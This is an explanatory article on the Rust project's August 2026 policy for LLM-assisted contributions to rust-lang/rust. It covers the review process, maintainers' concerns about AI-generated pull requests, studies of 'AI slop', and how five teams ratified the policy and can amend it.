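# The Rust project's policy on AI-generated contributions to rust-lang/rust

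## What is rust-lang/rust, and what was decided in August 2026?

rust-lang/rust is the public code repository of the Rust programming language. It holds Rust's compiler, the program that turns source code into software a machine can run, and the standard library, a stock of ready-made code that almost every Rust program uses. On 5 August 2026 Jynn Nelson, in *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy*, announced that five teams of the Rust project had adopted rules for contributors who use large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI that writes text and code. The rules allow many uses of LLMs and restrict others, and they apply to this one repository.

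### Rust and its compiler

Programmers use Rust for software that has to be fast and work closely with hardware, such as operating systems and device drivers. Course slides from Vassar College present it as a modern systems language for the same purposes as C, which is decades older. C programmers decide when a program reserves and frees memory, and their mistakes are a common source of security flaws. Many later languages avoid this problem with garbage collection, which finds and frees unused memory while the program runs but sacrifices some speed and control. Rust's compiler instead checks how a program handles memory before it runs, and rejects the program if it breaks the language's rules. Because of these checks, the Rust Project's *Ownership and Lifetimes* calls the language completely memory-safe, with no garbage collector.

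Some very large projects now rely on this. Google's *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reported that memory-safety flaws had fallen below 20% of all Android vulnerabilities for the first time. That figure covers changes in C, C++, Java, Kotlin and Rust, not just Rust. Linux kernel developers added Rust as an experiment in version 6.1 and declared the experiment concluded at their 2025 Maintainers Summit. Miguel Ojeda noted in a patch, quoted by Greg KH (2025) on the kernel mailing list, that Rust was by then in millions of devices through Android.

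In practice, all of these projects compile their code with rustc, the compiler in rust-lang/rust. A developer can write flawless Rust and still ship a faulty program if rustc translates it wrongly or the standard library contains a mistake. So who writes the code in this repository, and how carefully, matters even to people who have never contributed to it.

The Rust Project's *High-level overview of the compiler source* describes the repository's contents. The compiler consists of around 50 interdependent packages, which Rust programmers call crates. Next to it are the standard library, the test suite, and rustdoc, a tool that generates documentation pages from source code. The build system, bootstrap, has the job of assembling all of this into a working Rust distribution. The repository also pulls in some code from elsewhere, including Rust's own version of LLVM, a C++ code base that the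 compiler uses to generate machine code. (LLVM has nothing to do with LLMs, despite the name.)

### How a change gets in

Anyone may propose a change to rust-lang/rust by opening a pull request (PR) on GitHub, which hosts the repository. A project member must review the PR before it becomes part of the code.

Suppose a contributor has found a program that makes the compiler crash and has written a fix. Under the Rust Project's *PR lifecycle*, they run a style check on their own machine and open a PR with a description of what the fix changes and why. An automated system called continuous integration (CI) immediately builds the compiler with the change and runs the test suite, and repeats this each time the contributor updates the PR. CI catches many mistakes before anyone looks at the code.

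Meanwhile, a program called rustbot picks a reviewer from a pool that depends on which files the PR changes, though the author can also request someone by name. Under the Rust Project's *Review Policy*, at least one person who knows the relevant code must review every PR to the compiler. A reviewer who does not know it well enough is expected to pass the PR on. Besides looking for bugs, the reviewer judges whether the code will stay readable and maintainable, and whether a change that looks harmless by itself causes problems in the wider design.

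The reviewer may ask for revisions, sometimes over several rounds. If a fix might break existing programs, the reviewer can request a crater run, which uses the modified compiler to build every package on crates.io, Rust's public package registry. If a change is substantial, the reviewer can ask the whole team for a formal decision.

Once satisfied, the reviewer posts the comment "r+", addressed to another program, bors, which handles all merges. Bors puts the PR in a queue, runs all the tests on every platform that Rust supports, and merges it into the main branch if they pass. The fix then appears in the next nightly compiler, the daily test version. If it causes a serious regression, the project prefers to take it out quickly and bring it back later with a correction.

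Reviewers are the scarce resource in this process. The Rust Project tells its contributors that CI capacity is plentiful, but reviewers mostly work on the compiler in their free time. A triage group regularly goes through PRs that have had no discussion for two weeks to get them moving again. When Nelson wrote the announcement, 1,281 PRs were open.

### Soundness

Rust's maintainers worry more about mistakes that break soundness than about most others. The Rust Project's *How Safe and Unsafe Interact* traces the language's design to this single property: "No matter what, Safe Rust can't cause Undefined Behavior." Behavior is undefined when a program does something for which the language's rules set no outcome. The program might crash, return wrong data, overwrite memory that belongs to something else, or appear to work for years. The Rust Project's *Behavior considered undefined* lists many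 causes, including data races, in which two parts of a program use the same memory at the same time without coordination, and references to memory that the program has already freed.

Four lines of code are enough to show what the guarantee means in practice:

```rust
let mut scores = vec![10, 20, 30];
let first = &scores[0];
scores.push(40);
println!("{}", first);
```

The first line creates a list of three numbers, stored side by side in one block of memory. The second line stores a reference to the first number, in effect its address. The third line adds a fourth number. If the block has no room left, the library reserves a larger block, moves the numbers there and frees the old one. The address in `first` would then point into freed memory, and the last line would read whatever is there. Programmers call this error a use after free, and attackers have long exploited it.

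Rust does not compile this program. The compiler does not allow the list to change while `first` is in use, so it rejects the line that would make the list grow. A C compiler would often accept the equivalent mistake because it cannot track every pointer through a large program.

The guarantee also covers some errors that only show up while a program is running. The Brown University edition of the Rust textbook gives the example of a program that tries to read the hundredth item of a three-item list. Rust stops the program with an error message. In C, the same read is undefined behavior and may return data from memory outside the list.

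The compiler cannot check some necessary operations, so a programmer can mark these with the keyword `unsafe` and take over responsibility for them. Such code is sound if no safe code that uses it can trigger undefined behavior. Much of the standard library contains unsafe code, which people have checked by hand. The guarantee in the example above therefore depends on both the compiler's check and the library's hand-checked code, and both are in rust-lang/rust. The Rust Project says of the most basic types that "if integers and slices are broken, everyone is broken." (A slice is a view into a list.) A PR that damages either the check or the library code can make programs around the world unsafe without any change to their source code, and it can be merged with every test passing if no test triggers the fault.

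### Teams and decisions

Teams decide on such changes. The Rust Project's *All Rust Teams* listed 124 active teams in August 2026, from the compiler team to small groups for embedded devices. Each team makes its own decisions within an area called its purview. The Leadership Council, which replaced an earlier core team, sits above them. According to the Rust Project's *Leadership Council*, the council has one representative for each of the seven top-level teams: compiler, dev tools, infrastructure, language, library, moderation, and Launching Pad, a temporary home for teams without a parent.

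The Council coordinates, assigns work that no team owns, and should almost never decide against a team's wishes. Its listed duties include establishing the Rust project's official position. It cannot remove the moderation team, which upholds the code of conduct and mediates conflicts, and it can change that team's purview only if the moderators agree.

Nobody ranks above the Council. Some open-source projects have a "benevolent dictator", usually the founder, who has the last word on any dispute. Rust doesn't, as Nelson pointed out when explaining why nobody could simply have banned LLMs or declared them a tool like any other. Decisions need consensus. Council representatives are asked whether they object to a proposal rather than whether they agree with it, so they can let through a proposal they dislike. A proposal passes once all but at most two representatives have reviewed it and consented,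 no objections remain unresolved, and at least ten days have passed for feedback.

Individual teams have their own procedures, and two of them matter for the LLM policy. The Rust Project's *Proposals, Approvals and Stabilization* defines both as the compiler team uses them:

- A **final comment period (FCP)** is the formal way to establish that a team agrees. Designated members must sign off on the proposal, and a ten-day wait follows in which people can still raise concerns. In the version that the Rust Project describes for its language team, a bot posts a list of checkboxes, and the wait begins once enough members have ticked theirs.
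- A **major change proposal (MCP)** is lighter. One team member other than the proposer has to endorse it, or "second" it, and then the ten days run. An unresolved concern blocks it. The LLM policy uses a stricter variant for its own amendments, with two approvals and no concerns from each of the teams that adopted it.

In both procedures, a single member with a serious concern can delay a decision until the concern is resolved. This works for most technical questions because the experts in an area eventually agree, but ethical disagreements between members are harder to settle this way.

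Contributors discuss the project mostly on Zulip, a chat platform that sorts conversations by topic. They record settled rules in the Forge, the project's online handbook, which they edit through PRs as they do code. The LLM policy was added in PR 1040, according to the project's discussion thread *Rust-lang/rust LLM policy*.

### The announcement of 5 August 2026

Nelson, who originally wrote the policy, also helps maintain the compiler's developer guide. Five teams, which the policy calls the "ratifying teams", adopted it. Four of them correspond to parts of the repository: compiler, libs (the standard library), rustdoc (the documentation tool) and bootstrap (the build system). The fifth, types, works on implementing the language's semantics and defining them formally, so its work is closely related to soundness.

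Under the policy's one-line summary, LLMs are acceptable as a means to "answer questions, analyze, distill, refine, check, suggest, review. But not to create."

Under the Rust Project's *LLM Usage Policy*, LLM use is "conditionally allowed, when done with care". Contributors may privately ask an LLM about the code or have it check a draft without disclosing it. They may also use an LLM for translation or to find bugs if they disclose it. The outright bans mainly cover LLM-written comments, documentation and diagnostics (the error and warning messages that the compiler shows to users). As part of an experiment, the project may also accept LLM-generated code if a reviewer has agreed in advance to look at it and the change meets several other conditions. It's FOSS, a news site about open-source software, ran the headline *AI Can No Longer Rampage Through Rust's Code Repo*, which suggests a complete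 ban, though the article itself refers to a "tiered system".

The policy will change little for many contributors. Nelson named four groups it affects: people who review or moderate PRs, authors of PRs with LLM-generated code, people who find issues with an LLM and report them, and people who quote an LLM directly in an issue or comment.

The policy binds only the teams that ratified it and their subteams, and only in rust-lang/rust. The language team, which designs new features of Rust, has not ratified it. The policy also doesn't cover all of the code in rust-lang/rust, since some of it comes from other repositories. It is not the Rust project's position on AI. Nelson wrote that it is "not an official stance on LLMs", and the Council, which would be responsible for setting one, has not adopted it.

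Other teams have chosen their own policies. The *AI POLICY* of rust-analyzer, the project's tool for code editors, allows contributors to use AI and asks them to disclose it, but expects them to write their own comments. The team behind Clippy, a program that points out likely mistakes in Rust code, instead adopted the rust-lang/rust policy for its own repository, substituting "the Clippy team" for references to the ratifying teams.

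## Why did Rust's maintainers want written rules about LLMs?

In the announcement, Nelson complained less about faulty code than about how LLMs were affecting the way people in the project work together. Some uses had helped, such as translating messages that contributors had drafted in their native language, or looking for unhelpful error messages that beginners might run into. But reviewers could no longer tell from a good-looking PR whether its author had put any work into it. They were also getting more code than they could handle, and some authors answered reviewers' questions by pasting them into an LLM. The moderators had worked out rules for such cases, but newcomers had no way of knowing them.

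### What a polished pull request used to show

Before LLMs, a contributor could hardly write a well-tested, clearly described change to a compiler without learning how that part of the compiler worked. So reviewers could treat the quality of a PR as evidence about its author, and Nelson traced several of the project's habits to this. Reviewers were reluctant to close a PR because someone had worked hard on it. They were willing to rethink a design while the PR was open, which requires an author who understands the design. They also took a PR as a sign that its author might want to join the project and was worth mentoring.

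With an LLM, an author can produce an equally polished PR without doing the work. The author may not understand the code and may never come back, and if an autonomous agent opened the PR, there may be nobody to mentor. The reviewer discovers this only after spending time on the PR.

Rust's maintainers had been discussing LLMs for months. In February 2026 they wrote down their views on AI in a shared document, which nikomatsakis summarized in *Diverse perspectives on AI from Rust contributors and maintainers*. One of them, lcnr, wrote that LLMs "break nearly all of our current ways to detect effort" and that, as a result, the project spends its review and mentoring time on the wrong people. The contributors disagreed sharply about AI in general, but nikomatsakis listed the loss of these ways to detect effort among the points they agreed on.

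Misdirected mentoring hurts the project because mentoring is how it gets new reviewers. According to *code review in the rust compiler* (2024), the compiler team invites people to become reviewers only after an extended period of productive contributions. A beginner who gets an hour's explanation of the compiler may review other people's PRs years later, but someone who passes the explanation to an LLM probably won't. Nicholas Nethercote, another contributor to the February document, pointed out that when an LLM fixes an issue marked as easy, a human also loses a chance to learn.

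### Why correct code can cost more than it gives

The project has long had more people who want to write code than people willing to review it. In March 2024, 15 team members and 28 regular contributors had the authority to approve any PR to the compiler. In practice they reviewed only code in their own areas, so far fewer could judge a particular change. LLMs make it faster to write code without adding reviewers.

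Nelson argued that an LLM that looks for bugs does only part of a reviewer's work, because "reviewing is made of decisions." The reviewer has to decide whether the change is a good idea and whether the author has chosen a good approach. Under the Rust Project's review policy, the reviewer also has to consider the risk to existing programs, whether the change could make the compiler accept programs that it should reject, and whether another team must agree to it. If the change might make the compiler slower, they decide whether the benefit justifies that. They also ask themselves whether they could fix a bug that the change introduced, and whether someone reading the PR a year later could quickly reconstruct the reasons for it.

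A reviewer can't answer most of these questions by checking that the code works. In *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, Andrew Lamb gave an example from Apache DataFusion, a database query engine written in Rust. Several contributors sent in patches for the way DataFusion plans subqueries (queries nested inside other queries). Each patch added a special case for a new query and led to more bugs that produced wrong results. The maintainers eventually stopped accepting such patches and began to design a general solution. A reviewer had to consider the whole series of patches to see that it was going in the wrong direction.

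Lamb sees a lot of AI-generated code that is "correct" but solves the wrong problem, or a problem that nobody has. He added that human authors make the same mistakes, but a human who spends a week on a pointless change can only make so many of them.

A PR also creates work after it is merged, because someone has to maintain the code. Nethercote cited an essay in which the computer scientist Peter Naur argued that a program exists in its programmers' mental models as well as in its source code. If neither the author nor anyone else has such a model, the next person who needs to fix the code has to build one from scratch. The Rust project already has this problem with older code whose authors have left. Under the project's review policy, a PR that changes code nobody understands goes to the compiler team's weekly meeting, where it takes up several people's time. Nelson therefore called the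 code the smallest and in some ways least important part of a change, and cared more about whether the author understood it and had planned for its future.

Reviewers also have to read LLM-written code more closely than they are used to. While trying an LLM that suggested text in the editor, lcnr accepted some of its comments without realizing they were wrong. Another contributor, epage, argued that reviews are a poor way to catch such details. epage sees reviews mainly as a way to keep other people informed about changes and spread good practice, and thinks reviewers who have to check every line will either burn out or start approving PRs without really reading them.

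### Answers copied from an LLM

If reviewers can no longer tell from a PR whether its author understands it, they can still ask questions, such as why a function needs a new parameter or what happens if the list is empty. Someone who wrote the code can usually answer, and the reviewer can learn from a confused answer what to explain.

This stops working when the author pastes the question into an LLM and posts its reply. The reviewer gets a fluent answer but learns nothing about what the author knows. Nelson called this a waste of everyone's time, since reviewers who want an LLM's opinion can ask one themselves. It was the biggest factor in potential burnout for Jieyou Xu, a member of the compiler team.

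LLM-written text can also cause misunderstandings between people who mean well. The contributor Boxy observed that readers who don't know an LLM wrote a text may find meaning in it that isn't there. A PR description may suggest that the author has misunderstood something when they haven't, or its tone may seem hurtful. After this happens a few times, reviewers start to wonder whether a person wrote other PRs, including those written entirely by their authors.

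Bug reports have the same problem. Jubilee Young described one that contained an LLM's "analysis" of the compiler's output but not the files needed to reproduce the bug. The analysis was so condensed that Young couldn't tell what the reporter had seen, and the reporter became rather hostile when asked.

### The rules before August 2026

The compiler team had tried to deal with some of this in 2025, when Jieyou Xu proposed a rule called *Empower reviewers to reject burdensome PRs*. It covered PRs with needlessly long descriptions, PRs that contradicted themselves, and PRs whose authors had clearly misunderstood the code. A reviewer could ask for a shorter description, shorten it themselves, or close the PR, and didn't have to defend the decision at length. Xu named generative AI as a major source of such PRs, but the rule also applied to human work, so that reviewers wouldn't have to find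 out how an author had produced the code.

By July 2025, even this modest proposal had entered its final comment period with concerns still open. One member had worried that the wording would discourage people from using AI as an aid, and another concern was about dropping a requirement to disclose AI use. A later copy of the Rust Project's *Proposal* lists all the concerns as resolved.

The rule worked best on PRs with obvious faults. When a PR looks polished, the reviewer may have to do much of the review before discovering that the author doesn't understand the change.

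The moderators had set up dedicated channels and a moderation policy for LLM contributions, but Nelson described the period as a "wild west" with inconsistent enforcement, in which the practical rule was "anything goes, as long as it's not obviously horrible". Some people's first PRs proposed risky optimizations to MIR, an intermediate form the compiler translates programs into. Others wrote in their PR descriptions that they had verified the change with `git diff --check`, which looks for stray spaces and leftover merge markers but doesn't test whether the code works.

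RFC 3959, a competing proposal to the Rust Project from May 2026, gives a more favorable account. It says rust-lang/rust had a stopgap measure against spam under which moderators swiftly rejected slop and banned repeat offenders. It describes the measure as popular and effective, and proposes extending it to all of the project's repositories. The two accounts are probably about different cases. Moderators could act quickly when someone had submitted LLM output with hardly any human involvement. They had much less evidence to act on when a contributor had put in some effort and understood part of the change.

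The rules were also hard to find, though Nelson slightly overstated this by saying they were not published anywhere. Anyone could read Xu's proposal on GitHub, but a newcomer had no particular reason to look for it there. As a result, contributors had their PRs closed for reasons they didn't understand, and reviewers had no clear public rule to cite when closing them.

In the PR that introduced the new policy, *Add an LLM policy for rust-lang/rust* (2026), Nelson, who posts as jyn514, considered having no policy at all. That would save a lot of argument and avoid appearing to officially approve of LLMs. But moderators would have to keep deciding each case separately, authors would depend even more on which reviewer they got, and people who wanted to use an LLM responsibly would have no guidance. Nelson thought the project had a policy either way, and the only choice was whether to keep it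 as an unofficial list of notes or stand by it publicly.

### Evidence from other projects

Maintainers of many other projects have reported the same problems, and several groups have tried to measure them. For *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026), Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose searched 10,000 popular and mature GitHub repositories for PRs that maintainers had marked as AI slop, meaning low-quality contributions generated with AI. They looked for words such as "slop" and "ai spam" in titles and labels, and found 1,786 PRs after removing 173 false matches by hand.

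The oldest of these PRs dates from July 2024. Very few followed until mid-2025, when the numbers began to rise. The monthly count reached 50 in October 2025, 62 in January 2026 and a peak of 342 in May 2026, and it was almost as high in June and July. Maintainers merged 11 of the 1,786, or 0.6%. They usually closed the others quickly. Half of the PRs closed without a merge were closed within about six hours, though a few slow cases raise the mean to 3.25 days.

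Maintainers are unlikely to merge a PR they have just labeled slop, so the low merge rate is less informative than it looks. Raskin and colleagues also compared their sample with an older study of 166,884 PRs from before AI coding tools, about 85% of which maintainers had merged. The median PR in both groups had one commit and changed two files, so a typical slop PR is no larger than an ordinary one. This fits Nelson's point that reviewers can't judge a PR by its appearance.

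The total is a lower bound, since many maintainers close such PRs without calling them slop. Some of the growth may also come from wider use of the word "slop". Only 76 of the 10,000 repositories had any flagged PRs, and two of them, huggingface/transformers and pallets/click, accounted for about 42% of the total. A search like this also misses the PRs that worry Nelson most, the ones that look good enough for a reviewer to spend hours on before giving up.

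*AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of labels by counting all PRs in 294 widely used repositories. It compares the figures for 2025 with predictions from a statistical model fitted to weekly data from 2023 and 2024. Contributors opened 6.8% more PRs than predicted, which is about 520 extra a week across the whole sample, or fewer than two per repository. The share of PRs that maintainers merged was only about 1% below the prediction overall, but 18% below it for people who contributed to a repository just once.

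These changes are modest overall but large among newcomers, the group in which Rust's reviewers used to look for future colleagues. The model can't show that AI caused them, because there was no comparison group without AI, and anything else that changed in 2025 would also affect the figures. Reviewers may also have become more suspicious of strangers and rejected some PRs that they would have accepted before. The number of new issues fell by 8%, though Afroz and colleagues had predicted a rise. Their data also end in December 2025, before most of the growth that Raskin and colleagues found.

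The figure that has attracted the most attention comes from a Linux Foundation Research survey, *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era* (2026), which put the share of AI slop at about a quarter of incoming PRs. According to Rudra's *Red Hat Funded a Report* (2026), the software company Red Hat sponsored the work, with contributions from Futurewei and two groups connected with the foundation, OpenSSF and LF AI & Data. The figure is based on answers from 111 of the survey's 234 respondents, not on a count of PRs. The organizers recruited people through newsletters and social media, including Red Hat's own channels, and the questionnaire took 15 to 20 minutes. People with strong feelings about AI were probably more willing to spend that time, so the 25% is best read as an impression among interested maintainers and contributors.

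Other answers in the survey are more useful for testing Nelson's argument that code has become easier to write but not to review. Respondents estimated that AI cut the time they spent writing code by 52% on average. But among maintainers of projects with more than 50 contributors, 69% reported more incoming contributions and 64% said reviews now took longer. These are estimates too, but they fit Nelson's argument.

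DataFusion, for example, had about 300 open PRs in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October. The number of accounts opening their first PR there each month more than tripled between June and October. One account opened 12 PRs in less than three hours. Lamb concluded that most of the new PRs almost certainly came from short prompts to coding agents, with little or no human review, but thought most of the people involved meant well.

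Until then, Lamb had followed the principle that anyone who took the trouble to learn DataFusion and write a PR deserved a proper review. With so many PRs this became impossible, which Lamb found deeply demotivating. The project now limits contributors without write access to three open PRs at a time. Its maintainers also close PRs much sooner if the author ignores review comments or replies with unedited output from an agent. A persistent reviewer can still improve a PR, and Lamb described a change that shrank from more than 1,200 lines to 191 over several rounds of review. But that took sustained attention from a reviewer, which is in short supply, and the number of open PRs was still climbing on 1 December.

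### How much of the backlog comes from LLMs?

None of this shows how many LLM-written PRs rust-lang/rust receives. Raskin and colleagues don't mention the repository, and a search for the word "slop" could easily miss a project whose reviewers close PRs for being "burdensome". DataFusion is more similar to rust-lang/rust than most projects are because its contributors also write in Rust. But its sharpest increase came after Rust adopted its policy, and a flood of PRs at DataFusion doesn't prove there was one at Rust.

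Rust's reviewers were also behind before LLMs became popular. In an undated plan for a new group of reviewers, the Rust Project listed several neglected PRs whose numbers place them in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. It attributed the neglect to lost notifications, changes in how much time people had from month to month, and a shortage of reviewers who knew the relevant code. A related plan set a target of about ten days for substantial feedback, which suggests that contributors often waited longer.

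Nelson counted 1,281 open PRs in August 2026, but that number is weak evidence of LLMs' effect. Nelson mentioned "dozens" of LLM PRs from before the policy, which would have been a small part of the queue even if all of them had still been open. The length of the queue is also a poor measure of the damage. If a reviewer spends an evening on a PR and closes it after realizing that the author can't explain it, the queue gets shorter even though the reviewer has lost the evening.

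## How was the policy adopted without agreement on AI, and who can change it?

In March 2025, the Rust Project (2025) reported in a Leadership Council update that members were discussing an AI policy for the whole organization but had not yet produced a specific proposal. Almost a year and a half later, the organization still had no such policy. Nelson got a policy adopted for rust-lang/rust alone by asking only the teams that do most of their work in that repository and by keeping the wider argument about AI out of the discussion.

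### From Zulip to a pull request

Most of the early debate took place on Zulip, in a channel that only project members can read. According to jyn514's pull request, it ran to more than 3,000 messages, not counting the discussion on GitHub. Members spent more than a month trying to agree on rules for the whole project without making significant progress. Nelson wrote that the people behind the new draft were "cutting our losses" so that moderators would at least have something better than ad hoc decisions.

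Nelson opened the PR on 17 April 2026. It added a page to the Forge handbook, because Nelson wanted a "living document" that people would keep editing. Major proposals usually go through a request for comments (RFC), which tends to stay unchanged after the project accepts it.

Rustbot randomly picked Jieyou Xu, who had proposed the 2025 rule on burdensome PRs, from four possible reviewers. Xu liked the draft, partly because it was short enough that people might read it, but withheld formal approval until there was wider agreement. Xu expected that agreement to come through a joint final comment period (FCP) of four teams.

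Others wanted to go further, and on 4 May clarfonthey (2026) opened RFC 3959, *Project-wide LLM policy*, the competing proposal for all of Rust's repositories. Meanwhile, Nelson's narrower PR kept growing. By 17 May it had 65 comments in the main thread and 284 on particular lines, according to *Rust's Draft LLM Policy Draws the Right Line* (2026). By June it had 69 commits, or separate sets of edits.

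### The limits on discussion

Nelson's first draft contained rules for the debate as well as for LLMs. "No comment on this PR may mention the following topics", it began, and it listed four:

- the long-term social or economic impact of LLMs
- the environmental impact of LLMs
- the copyright status of LLM output
- moral judgements about people who use LLMs

Nelson asked the moderation team to help keep the four topics out of the PR because members had already discussed almost every angle "to death" on Zulip and still disagreed. Nelson called the topics important but thought the PR was the wrong place for them, since rust-lang/rust needed rules however those debates turned out.

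The draft also included questions for anyone who was unhappy with it: whether they could suggest a concrete improvement, whether that improvement would make agreement harder to reach, whether they could live with the disruption to their own work, and whether it was "worth blocking the policy over". The last question mattered most because the procedure lets one member's concern hold up everyone else.

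On 15 May, Drew DeVault reprinted the list from jyn514's pull request on his blog without commentary. Quotes from the thread were also spreading elsewhere, and people from outside the project began to comment. One, worried that LLMs might create inequality, objected that ignoring an obvious issue would not make it go away.

The objection has some force, because the limits did not affect both sides equally. Someone who valued LLMs as an aid to learning could say so in the PR, as Nelson did when summarizing the motivation, but someone who rejected LLMs entirely because of their effect on the climate could only criticize individual clauses. Outsiders also had no access to the earlier debate. When a commenter pointed out on the first day that the Zulip links were private, Nelson replied that the PR was aimed more at project members than at the broad community.

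Still, repeating these arguments would probably not have changed the outcome, because they mostly support a total ban, and Nelson already thought the teams were unlikely to agree on one. clarfonthey disliked some of the wording but defended the thread's purpose, which was to help maintainers who had "absolutely no idea what to do" with LLM contributions.

Nelson later softened the rule. The four subjects became "off topic for this PR specifically", and the description now linked to a separate thread on ethical issues. It also included a note that US lawyers had given the project initial confirmation that LLM output was unlikely to cause copyright problems under US law, but that the project still had to check with lawyers in the EU and elsewhere. Copyright was hard to keep out of the discussion because the draft defined trivial changes using a term from copyright law, and commenters argued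 about whether it fit.

### Teams or Council?

In mid-May Niko Matsakis, who had summarized the maintainers' views on AI in February, said that the Leadership Council should make this decision. Matsakis thought outsiders would take the rules for rust-lang/rust as Rust's position on AI, regardless of the policy's wording, because the repository is so central to the project. Reporters might also call the Rust Foundation, the nonprofit that supports the project, to ask about the policy. Matsakis had earlier withdrawn a plan for the language team to work with Symposium, an AI-related initiative, after others argued that it would commit the whole project.

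The timing frustrated Jakub Beránek, who posts as Kobzol. Nelson had written the policy for one repository so that it would not have to go through the Council. According to Beránek, several earlier policies proposed for rust-lang/rust had failed because somebody wanted them to cover the whole project, and the larger proposal got stuck. Beránek had asked Matsakis about this pattern a month before, and called it a filibuster.

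Matsakis dropped the concern, accepting that the teams had the right to set rules for the code they review, but still doubted that it was wise to decide this way. Matsakis would have preferred the Council to appoint a group to gather opinions and data, perhaps with a quick interim ban on slop. Collecting more than 40 approvals, by Matsakis's estimate, did not look faster than asking the Council.

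Matsakis also had no vote. The compiler and types teams each have a smaller group that signs off on major decisions, and Matsakis belongs to both teams but isn't in either group. No one knew what the project as a whole thought, either. Matsakis had met with survey experts to plan a questionnaire for members but never finished it.

### The approvals

Oli Scherer, a member of the sign-off groups of both the compiler and types teams, started the joint FCP. People inside the project found it confusing. On 24 May clarfonthey tried to work out its progress, assuming that a team had approved once no more than two of its designated members had yet to sign off. clarfonthey later updated the count, and the figures below are based on both versions of it in jyn514's pull request.

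| Team | Members asked | Approvals needed | First count | Updated count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Types | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Rustdoc | 9 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Compiler | 13 | 11 | 10 | 11 |
| Libs | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Scherer and Santiago Pastorino were on both the compiler and types team lists, so these 32 places belonged to 30 people. Nelson later referred to "nightmare" approval requirements involving 30 people. The count did not include bootstrap, the fifth ratifying team, and it is unclear when or how its members approved.

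The libs team was one approval short, and an FCP's ten-day wait cannot begin while a concern is open. On 23 May the project locked the thread as "too heated". Nelson unlocked it a day later, after the RustWeek conference, which had kept many members busy. Josh Triplett of the libs team then explained that one concern dated from before the lock, and that the lock had prevented somebody from filing another. Triplett promised to spend substantial time on both concerns that week instead of letting the block "sit there", and began talks with Nelson and two other members. On 10 June Nelson reported that they had found a way forward but that there was no time to write it up that week.

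The exact dates of the final approvals and the merge are unknown. The PR was still open on 11 June, and on 5 August Nelson announced only that the five teams had adopted the policy "recently". If the ten-day wait began after Nelson's message of 10 June and ran in full, the merge came no earlier than about 20 June. If the merge also preceded the announcement, the last required approval came by about 26 July.

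### How consensus shaped the text

Nelson had considered and rejected several other policies. Nelson thought a complete ban was unlikely to win agreement and that even attempting one would drive many people out of the project. A rule that allowed "responsible and appropriate" use would have left moderators to argue over those words in every case. It also would not have addressed the harm to trust from work that merely feels LLM-generated.

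Another option was to hold newcomers to stricter rules than project members. This would have made moderation much easier, but Nelson thought it would reinforce existing power structures and seem unfriendly. The final policy does exempt members from one of its conditions for LLM-written code.

In an FCP, a few determined opponents could have held up either a ban or unrestricted use. The adopted policy's list of principles therefore begins by stating that Rust Project members do not agree about AI and "likely never will". According to the policy, many members find value in AI, and many others consider its effects on society and the climate so severe that no use is acceptable. The policy thus includes ethical objections that commenters could not raise in the PR.

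According to the policy, both sides want a community of deep experts where everyone feels welcome and respected. They also agree that many people find LLM-generated text and code deeply unpleasant to review, and that many people learn a lot with the help of LLMs. An opponent of AI can accept the last point and still think those people should stop using LLMs. The rules likewise accommodate both views. Members who like LLMs can use them privately as much as they want, and reviewers who dislike them can refuse to review LLM-written code.

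Individual concerns also changed the wording. An early version allowed some LLM-written code but expected reviewers to consult an entire team before merging it. jackh726, from the types team, found this too limiting and saw it as a lack of trust in reviewers. jackh726 also wanted a firmer rule for authors, requiring them to talk first to the person who would review their code. The final policy includes that rule and does not require reviewers to consult the team.

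Manish Goregaokar of the rustdoc team filed a formal concern on 13 May about security work, which increasingly relies on AI-generated reports of flaws. Goregaokar resolved the concern once the draft let people attach such reports, provided they clearly marked the reports and wrote a comment that made sense without them.

Nelson described the result as a policy that "everyone kinda dislikes". Nelson did not think every rule was wholly good either, but hoped the shared discontent would push the project to improve its governance. The approvals therefore show that most of the roughly 30 people with a vote could accept the policy. They are weak evidence that those people liked it, and even weaker evidence of what everyone else in the project thought.

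### Changing or ending the policy

The policy sets out who can change it, and the requirements depend on the size of the change.

| Change | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Correcting a typo or making another minor edit | Ordinary approval of a PR |
| Changing the technical advice in the compiler's developer guide | Nothing special |
| Adding or canceling a rule | A major change proposal (MCP) in each of the five ratifying teams, with two approvals and no concerns |
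| Ending the policy by agreement | An FCP of the ratifying teams |
| Ending the policy because it harms the project | An objective concern about active harm, with evidence, that the Leadership Council accepts in an FCP |
| Replacing the policy | A policy from the proposed LLM committee or a similar project-wide body, which takes precedence |
| Changing these conditions | A Council FCP, if the other mechanisms prove unworkable |

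A new rule therefore needs ten approvals, whereas the original adoption needed at least 24 by clarfonthey's count, which covered only four teams. That makes an uncontroversial amendment far easier to pass, but a single concern in any of the five teams could still block a controversial one. The mid-May draft was stricter, requiring a majority of all members of the teams involved as well as no concerns.

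Tyler Mandry, a member of the compiler team, objected to this on 11 June. Mandry wrote that even within that team, it is hard to get a controversial decision through without anyone raising a concern, and that AI was guaranteed to be controversial. Mandry argued that requiring every ratifying team to do so would build in "a bias for inaction", and wanted each team to use whatever lightweight procedure it already had for such decisions. clarfonthey replied that the compiler and the standard library depend on each other too closely for their teams to have very different standards.

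The adopted policy keeps the requirement that Mandry criticized, but it allows the Council to change the conditions, especially if a team becomes "significantly hindered" in making decisions about its own area. This addresses part of the objection, though it is unclear whether Nelson added the provision because of it. Mandry also thought that a team could certainly withdraw without the consent of the others, and asked for the policy to say whether it could. The text adopted in August does not settle this.

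The Council can end the policy only if someone shows with evidence that it is harming the Rust project. A member's objection to LLMs on climate grounds would not be enough by itself, nor would a member's view that the rules are too strict.

### From LLM committee to LLM policy team

In mid-2026 Scherer, who now represents the moderation team on the Council, proposed a way to avoid such joint approvals in future. Under the plan, described in the Rust Project's *Program management update* (2026), the Council would delegate power to an LLM committee of four or five people, who would write and edit a policy for the whole project. Its members would hold different views on AI but be able to work together, and everyone in the project should feel comfortable approaching at least one of them. A group this small could also revise the rules as AI changes, without collecting another 30 signatures.

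The Council usually discusses such proposals in public GitHub issues and then decides by final comment period (FCP), according to *Leadership Council update* (Huss, 2026). Huss's list of the Council's recent accomplishments, dated 6 July, included a team to document how the project works but no LLM committee. The proposal was still under active discussion on 14 July, and the Council was still considering it when Nelson announced the policy on 5 August.

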